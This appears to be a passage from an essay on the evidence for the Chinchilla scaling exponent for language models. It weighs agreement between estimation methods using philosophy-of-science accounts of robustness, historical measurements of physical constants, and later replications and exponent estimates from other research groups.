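The faulty 2022 fit gave almost the same exponent for every resample, as a biased source would. Someone who expected a bad fit to give erratic answers would have mistaken that consistency for reliability. When numerical methods are applied to fixed data, it is usually more realistic to treat their errors as bias than as random variation, which is a reason to use different methods.

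Claveau also found that when independence comes in degrees, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation. Suppose two sources are either both reliable or both unreliable, but their biases are independent when they are unreliable. With the same numbers, two "yes" answers again multiply the odds by 7.25, more than they would if the sources were fully independent. In later work with Grenier, Claveau concluded that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb. Claveau's example offers little support for the Chinchilla agreement, because bad training settings would probably bias the methods in the same direction.

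### A new method should rule out a rival explanation

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach argues that definitions based on probabilistic independence do not fit how scientists use varied evidence. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant species jiggling in water. He found the same motion in pollen from other species, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause. He then found it in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical and shared many possible sources of error, so their results were far from independent. But each new experiment ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

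On Schupbach's account, a new method adds useful variety if it can distinguish the favored explanation from a remaining rival. We must expect the new method to give the same result as before if the favored explanation is true, and a different result if the rival is true. A matching result then counts against the rival.

How much support a matching result adds by eliminating a rival explanation depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it explained the earlier results. Suppose Approach 1 gives an exponent of 0.50, and three explanations account for it equally well: the true exponent is near 0.5 (50% probable), the procedure for picking the lowest curve created the result (30%), or biased training settings did (20%). Approach 2 does not pick from training curves, so a matching estimate eliminates the second explanation and raises the probability of the first to 50/70, or 71%. The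 probability of biased settings also rises, from 20% to 29%. If Approach 3 then matches but eliminates no other explanation, these probabilities do not change.

A rival explanation can weaken the support for a claim without contradicting it. If a procedure would return an exponent of 0.5 whatever the true value, its result gives little reason to believe that the exponent is 0.5, even though it could be. Ruling out this fault restores the result's support for the claim.

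### Rival explanations of the shared exponent

The table applies this test to the Chinchilla agreement, starting from Approach 1's estimate of 0.50. It lists other explanations for that estimate, or reasons it might not hold more widely.

| Rival explanation | Could Approach 2 rule it out? | Could Approach 3 rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors in Approach 1's runs | Mostly, if it used other runs | In part, because it reuses those runs |
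| Picking the lowest curve distorts the exponent | Yes, if the distortion is large | Yes, if the fit is sound |
| Points from unfinished runs distort it | Yes, it uses only finished runs | Yes, it uses only final losses |
| Learning rates or batch sizes favor some model sizes | No | No |
| The exponent is peculiar to this text or tokenizer | Not in the main analysis; repeats on web pages and code test the text in part | No |
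| Parameter counts are wrong | Only if the error is large and uneven | Only if the error is large and uneven |
| The recorded losses contain a common processing error | Only if it affects the methods differently | Only if it affects the methods differently |
| The exponent changes beyond the tested budgets | No | No |

Approach 2 provides most of the useful evidence because it can rule out explanations specific to Approach 1. Approach 3 mainly rules out the same explanations again, but it adds one check that the table does not show. Approaches 1 and 2 both find the best model size by comparing runs at equal compute, whereas Approach 3 fits the whole loss surface, so it can expose some errors that come from having too few model sizes near the optimum.

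A method also has to be precise enough to distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the true exponent is 0.46 and a fault in Approach 1 raised its estimate to 0.50. Approach 2 is too imprecise to detect a fault this small. But it could easily detect a fault that made Approach 1 estimate 0.50 when the true exponent was 0.73, since Approach 2's own estimate would then be more than eight standard errors too low.

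The published Approach 3 estimate was 0.46, the value expected if this hypothetical fault were real. Taken at face value, it was evidence for the fault, so counting it as a third confirmation of 0.50 was a mistake. The 2024 refit gave 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, a result about 60 times as likely if the true value is 0.50 as if it is 0.46. That factor is too high because the standard error doesn't account for the choice to exclude five runs, and restoring them moves the estimate by another 0.05.

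By Schupbach's test, a small change to one method can also be more informative than a new method. Repeating Approach 1 with learning rates tuned for each model size would look much like the original study, but it could rule out an explanation that none of the three methods addresses. When Pearce and Song made this change on their tiny models, the exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.49. Biologists exposed a false result in a similar way. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures called mesosomes, but these didn't appear consistently when researchers prepared the samples differently.

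The test works only on explanations that someone has thought of. UC Irvine's talk abstract *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) notes that influential arguments by elimination have failed because of alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen. In 2022, few readers would have listed the possibility that the program averaged the errors instead of adding them. Anyone weighing rival explanations should therefore leave some probability for ones not on the list. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) also questions how well Schupbach's account works for agreement between models. The Chinchilla methods are partly models and partly measurements, so this criticism matters most for the formulas they use to extrapolate.

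### Whether to rely on agreement at all

Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2019), in *Vindicating Methodological Triangulation*, draw on the mathematics of voting to defend using several methods when a researcher does not know which is best. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one method is right 90% of the time while two others are right 50% of the time. If the methods' errors are independent, following the majority gives the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing a method at random. A researcher who knew which method was best could use it alone and be right 90% of the time.

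In 2022, readers outside DeepMind didn't have the code and couldn't tell which method was faulty. Trusting the two methods that agreed, Approaches 1 and 2, over Approach 3 would have led them to the better answer, but the same policy would have failed with Kaplan's two methods, which agreed because they shared a mistake.

Trpin's *Against methodological gambling* objects that following the majority is a gamble whenever the methods disagree, and recommends withholding judgment in such cases. A reader in 2022 could have done this by treating the best model size at Gopher's compute budget as unresolved between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The DeepMind team had to choose a size to train Chinchilla, but they could do so without believing the disagreement was settled.

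Hudson (2014), in *Seeing Things*, doubts that agreement between independent sources has the special value philosophers often give it. *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (2014), a review of the book, contrasts such agreement with another reason for trusting a result, which is that a reliable process produced it. The Chinchilla case partly supports Hudson. The strongest evidence against the Approach 3 fit came from examining that fit, and simulations of Approach 2 alone revealed that method's bias. But comparing the methods also helped, since Approach 3's odd recommendation was one reason Besiroglu and colleagues doubted it.

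### Avogadro's number and the speed of light

Jean Perrin's 1913 case for the existence of atoms is the best-known example of agreement between very different methods. He compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They drew on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, Brownian motion, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The results ranged from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

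An error in the theory of gas viscosity would not explain why radioactive decay gave Perrin a similar value for Avogadro's number. The possible values also covered many powers of ten, so even agreement to within 25% was remarkable. The three Chinchilla methods agreed more closely in numerical terms, but their agreement ruled out fewer explanations because they used one set of training runs and because *a*, the scaling exponent for model size, can only lie between 0 and 1 if both model size and data grow with compute.

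Perrin's results also show how much error can remain. None of the thirteen values was noticeably too low, and the highest was about 25% too high, so they supported the existence of molecules much better than they determined Avogadro's number. Hudson disputes even their use as evidence for molecules, since atomic theory supplies some of his examples of episodes that, in his view, do not involve robustness reasoning.

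The record of other physical constants is less encouraging. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that the uncertainties stated for historical measurements and recommended values consistently understated the actual errors. They counted a *surprise* whenever a newer result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from an older one. If the stated uncertainties were right and the newer results nearly exact, this would happen about 2% of the time.

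The accepted value for the speed of light twice changed by much more than its stated uncertainty. The physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,796 ± 4 kilometers per second in 1929 and 299,776 ± 4 in 1941, and today's value is 299,792.458. If ±4 was a probable error (a range with an even chance of containing the true value), as was customary, the standard deviation was about 5.9. The 1941 value was then 3.4 standard deviations from the 1929 value, and today's is 2.8 from the 1941 value. The 1941 value was also less accurate than the 1929 one. Of the main optical measurements from 1928 to 1941, some used rotating mirrors and others used electrical shutters. They agreed to within about 10 kilometers per second, but all were at least 14 too low.

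Henrion and Fischhoff point out that estimating systematic errors always involves some judgment. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, describes the resulting dilemma between a wide interval, which is safer, and a narrow one, which is more precise and useful. The bootstrap intervals for Approaches 1 and 2 don't allow for the training settings and the text, so readers have to judge how much to widen them before applying them to language models in general.

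### Stopping the search for errors at agreement

Agreement is also less informative if it affects how hard analysts look for mistakes. Suppose a team rechecks its code whenever a new result differs from the first one, and stops checking as soon as the two match. It will miss mistakes that make the results agree. In the extreme case, the team revises every later analysis until it matches the first. The methods then always agree, whether the first result was right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that it was right. This can happen without dishonesty, because each correction may fix a real error.

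There is no direct evidence that the Chinchilla team did this. Its paper does not describe how the team checked each method, and a careful team that examined all three equally could still have missed the fault in Approach 3. The published results count slightly against the suspicion. A team that kept revising until its methods matched would probably not have left the third exponent at 0.46, and Hoffmann and colleagues openly discussed the difference and attributed it to curvature in the data. They may still have stopped investigating once they had an explanation that seemed reasonable, but no public record shows whether they did.

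The same caution applies to the 2024 refit, which recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, matching a rule of thumb. Readers cannot know whether Besiroglu and colleagues would have searched longer for problems if the ratio had been 6. They can check how much excluding the five outliers mattered, though, because the team also published the fit that included them.

Teams can reduce the risk by finishing their checks before they compare results. Some physicists add a secret constant to their estimates and remove it only when the analysis is final, so nobody knows before then whether the answer matches expectations. A scaling study could do something similar by having a different analyst run each method and hiding the exponents until every fit has passed its tests on simulated data.

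## Checking the answer against new training runs

New training runs can expose errors that no reanalysis of DeepMind's original 400 runs would reveal. Runs with the same text, code and compute range mainly test whether the original result was due to chance. Runs by another team on different text can also expose faults that all three methods share.

### Two models at 10²¹ FLOPs

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate of the best model size against Kaplan's at a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs. Kaplan's formula gives 4.68 billion parameters, and Approach 1 gives 2.86 billion. They trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters and one of 2.80 billion, with the same depth-to-width ratio, batch size and learning rates. The larger model was trained on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller one on about 60 billion, based on C ≈ 6ND. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

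An IsoFLOP curve is nearly symmetric in log N, so the optimum lies on the same side of the midpoint as the better model in such a pair. The midpoint here is √(2.80 × 4.74) ≈ 3.6 billion parameters. The result therefore puts the optimum below that size, at more than about 13 tokens per parameter. All three methods recommend between 2.3 and 2.9 billion parameters at this budget, so this result does not distinguish between them.

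This test added little new information because the team already had an IsoFLOP curve for its budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, one of the nine budgets in Approach 2. The expected margin was also small. The surface from the 2024 refit predicts a difference in loss of 0.009, about 2.4 times the typical chance difference between two runs.

### Two other collections of text

The team repeated Approach 2 on two other datasets and got an *a* of 0.50 for C4, a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 for GitHub code, compared with 0.49 for the main mixture.

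Each repeat used four compute budgets instead of nine. If chance error grows as the number of budgets shrinks, the standard error rises from 0.028 to about

0.028 × √(9/4) = 0.042.

The three values are then compatible with one another, and Kaplan's 0.73 is still almost five standard errors above the value for code. Hoffmann and colleagues took the match to suggest that their results do not depend on the dataset, as long as training does not repeat the text. The estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion, because they could easily miss a real difference of 0.05 between web pages and code.

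### Chinchilla against Gopher

The team's most ambitious test was to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, at 576 times the compute of the pair above.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |

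Chinchilla scored higher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower on four. It also predicted text better in all 19 parts the team tested of the Pile, a public collection of texts. The team gave these language-modelling results less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had the test passages in its training data.

On a log scale, the midpoint between Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and Gopher's 280 billion is 140 billion. Chinchilla performed better, so if size alone decided the outcome, the best model for this budget has fewer than about 140 billion parameters. A line that starts from 2.8 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOPs reaches 140 billion at Gopher's budget if *a* is 0.61, and about 290 billion if *a* is 0.73, which is Kaplan's exponent. The result therefore counts against Kaplan's exponent but is compatible with any exponent below 0.61. It is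 also compatible with the predictions of 40 billion parameters from the published Approach 3, 67 billion from Approach 1, and even 123 billion from the refit with its five outliers restored.

Also training a 40-billion-parameter model might not have settled the question. The 2022 surface predicts that this model would beat Chinchilla, and the refitted surface predicts that it would lose, but both predict a margin of only about 0.003, which is smaller than the typical chance difference between two runs.

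The two models differed in more than size and amount of data. DeepMind trained Gopher with the optimizer Adam and Chinchilla with its variant AdamW, and kept a more precise copy of Chinchilla's parameters during training. It also changed the tokenizer, the mixture of texts, the batch size and the learning rate. When it compared the two optimizer set-ups on a model with 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's was clearly better.

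These changes may explain much of the margin. On the Pile's web pages, Gopher scored 0.691 bits per byte and Chinchilla 0.667, where lower is better. DeepMind's table of training data implies about 3.7 bytes per token for web pages, so the gap is roughly 0.06 in loss per token. For models of these two sizes, the refitted surface predicts a gap of only 0.019 and the 2022 surface 0.037. The comparison is rough because DeepMind fitted the surfaces on different text. But the part of the gap that the surfaces don't predict is about as large as the expected penalty for a model four times too large or too small. Chinchilla's win is therefore weaker evidence against Kaplan's exponent than the test scores suggest.

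### From Kaplan's exponent to Chinchilla's

Porian and colleagues provided a much more independent check. They did over 900 training runs with their own code, a more recent transformer design and two text collections that DeepMind had not used, so a mistake in DeepMind's data processing could not affect their results. They first reproduced Kaplan's conditions, then changed them step by step, estimating *a* each time from equal-compute curves. Their method resembles Approach 2, but it finds each curve's lowest point by interpolation instead of fitting a parabola.

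| Conditions | *a* on RefinedWeb | *a* on OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

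The sequence starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute the same results would need with smaller batches. Porian and colleagues also reproduced the adjusted value, obtaining 0.717.

Their first correction adds the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token, to the compute count. Kaplan's team left it out, which made the line of best sizes too steep. Pearce and Song had found evidence for the same cause when they simulated Kaplan's conditions.

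The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its maximum. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. With a shorter warm-up, the best run at a low budget would have ended before or soon after 1.6 billion tokens, so small models needed extra text to get through Kaplan's warm-up. At low budgets, this raised the best number of tokens and lowered the best model size, which steepened the line of best model size against budget. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it has parameters.

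The Chinchilla team had expected matching the learning-rate decay to each run to matter, but it lowered *a* only from 0.602 to 0.571. In the last step, Porian and colleagues dropped the decay altogether and still got 0.497. Decay reduces the loss substantially but hardly changes how a budget should be divided.

The last step brought the exponent down to Chinchilla's value. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it changed several settings at once and the table doesn't separate their effects. Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens left small models with only a few hundred training steps. Porian and colleagues chose a new batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with β₂, which controls how much the optimizer averages over past steps.

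They tuned these settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which might have biased the results toward that ratio. They thought a large effect unlikely because the untuned settings already worked well for longer runs of small models, so tuning could improve those runs little. In the tuned runs on RefinedWeb, the optimum was 14 to 16 tokens per parameter across the tested budgets, so the tuning did not simply reproduce the ratio of 20.

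The prediction of 77 billion parameters is close to Chinchilla's 70 billion, but it is extrapolated from curves whose largest budget was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's. The 95% interval of 70 to 86 billion accounts only for random error. When the team also counted the compute of the attention layers, *a* rose to 0.505 and the prediction rose to 94 billion, outside that interval. Both ways of counting are defensible, and the team could not determine which was better.

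### Exponents from other groups

Several developers have since estimated the exponent for their own models. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) gives three values, one for each of three text collections, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives one. Two more estimates come from *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which compared transformers with newer designs. The table lists the results for ordinary transformers, most of which Czech and colleagues compiled.

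| Original source | Text | Method | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek LLM* | Early in-house collection | Approach 2 | 0.450 |
| *DeepSeek LLM* | Later in-house collection | Approach 2 | 0.524 |
| *DeepSeek LLM* | OpenWebText2 | Approach 2 | 0.578 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Meta's training mixture | Approach 2 | 0.463 |
| *Olmo Hybrid* | Web text | Approach 3 | 0.458 |
| *xLSTM Scaling Laws* | Web text | Approach 2 | 0.575 |
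| Porian and colleagues | RefinedWeb | Interpolated equal-compute curves | 0.497 |
| Porian and colleagues | OpenWebText2 | Interpolated equal-compute curves | 0.518 |

Meta reported the data exponent, *b* = 0.537, so the table gives 1 − *b*. For the budget of its largest model, Meta predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, although the bias of Approach 2 on these data may have inflated the ratio.

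Studies that assume α = β, such as *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), do not belong in the table because that assumption already implies that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

### Data, method or noise

The exponents in the table range from 0.45 to 0.58. If a model has 2.8 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOPs, scaling it to Gopher's budget gives 49 billion parameters with the lowest exponent and 112 billion with the highest.

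DeepSeek's team attributed the differences among its three values to text quality, arguing that better text favors larger models. This explanation is plausible because the team used the same method each time. But Porian and colleagues also trained on OpenWebText2 and got 0.518, compared with DeepSeek's 0.578. They suspect DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens.

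Porian and colleagues' own results suggest that training settings matter more than the choice between similar web collections. At every step of their sequence, the exponents for the two collections differed by less than 0.03. Tuning the settings and dropping the decay lowered *a* by 0.074 on RefinedWeb and by 0.056 on OpenWebText2. Training settings could also explain the high exponent of 0.575 for transformers in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* reports that this exponent matches the one from Porian and colleagues, but it matches their value from the untuned step with decay (0.571), not their final result (0.497).

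The estimation method probably accounts for a few hundredths, judging by refits of the Llama 3 and Chinchilla runs. The table is not enough to test this, because only one row uses Approach 3, and that study also used different text and settings.

The remaining possible explanation is chance. *Olmo Hybrid* reported exponents of 0.458 for the transformer, 0.492 for a hybrid design and 0.554 for a purely recurrent one, which processes text through a running memory. The models had only 60 to 760 million parameters, and the three exponents were statistically indistinguishable. A difference of almost 0.1 in a study of that size may therefore be due to chance.

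Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the whole spread in the table. If every study were estimating the same exponent with the Chinchilla paper's standard error of 0.028, a spread this wide would occur about one time in 500. This figure is rough because the calculation treats all eight values as independent and equally precise, which they are not. Training settings and chance look like the largest sources of the spread, and real differences between texts probably add to it.

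Disagreements about the ratio of tokens to parameters are just as hard to explain. Hu and colleagues, who built the small open model MiniCPM, used Approach 3 and found a higher best ratio than Chinchilla's. They attributed the difference to improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues replied that their models include most of those improvements and still follow a law very close to Chinchilla's.

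### Scoring the methods on larger models

None of these groups could check its exponent against a known answer. *ScAn-Bench* built a test in which the answer is approximately known, using a statistical predictor of training results based on 4,524 loss measurements from language models with 16 million to 1 billion parameters. Each method used only simulated runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs to predict the best model at 20 times more compute. *ScAn-Bench* repeated the test ten times with randomly drawn training settings.

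The best way to extrapolate depended on how the runs were chosen. With runs laid out as in Approach 1 or 2, a straight line through the best sizes accurately predicted the best size at the larger budget. The line did worse with randomly chosen runs because they do not trace the best sizes closely, and the loss formula of Approach 3 worked better for those runs.

That formula predicted the loss better than it predicted the best model size, so a good fit to the losses is only limited evidence that Approach 3 divides compute correctly.

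These results support the procedures behind Approaches 1 and 2, at least for modest extrapolations. But the test is too coarse to check the exponent, because exponents of 0.46 and 0.50 give model sizes only 13% apart over a factor of 20 in compute. The larger runs in the test were also simulated, using a predictor whose median error on unseen runs was about 0.01, roughly the difference in loss between DeepMind's two models at 10²¹ FLOPs. The rankings of the methods stayed the same when the team used a different predictor or fitted the original one to separate halves of the data, so they probably don't depend on one faulty predictor.

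### Roughly equal growth

The best evidence that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates comes from the exponents that other groups measured. All eight in the table are closer to 0.5 than to Kaplan's 0.73, and they average 0.51. The groups used different text, code and training settings, so a fault in DeepMind's runs cannot explain their results. Porian and colleagues also give a reason to discount Kaplan's value, since they reproduced it and then removed the difference by correcting specific features of the experiment.

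The same studies are evidence against treating 0.50 as a precise constant. Two groups got different exponents from the same text collection, and tuning the training changed one group's exponent by more than 0.05. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the exponents in the table imply that the optimal model size grows by a factor of 22 to 54. Over that increase, a laboratory that starts at 20 tokens per parameter would end at about 40 with the lowest exponent and about 7 with the highest.
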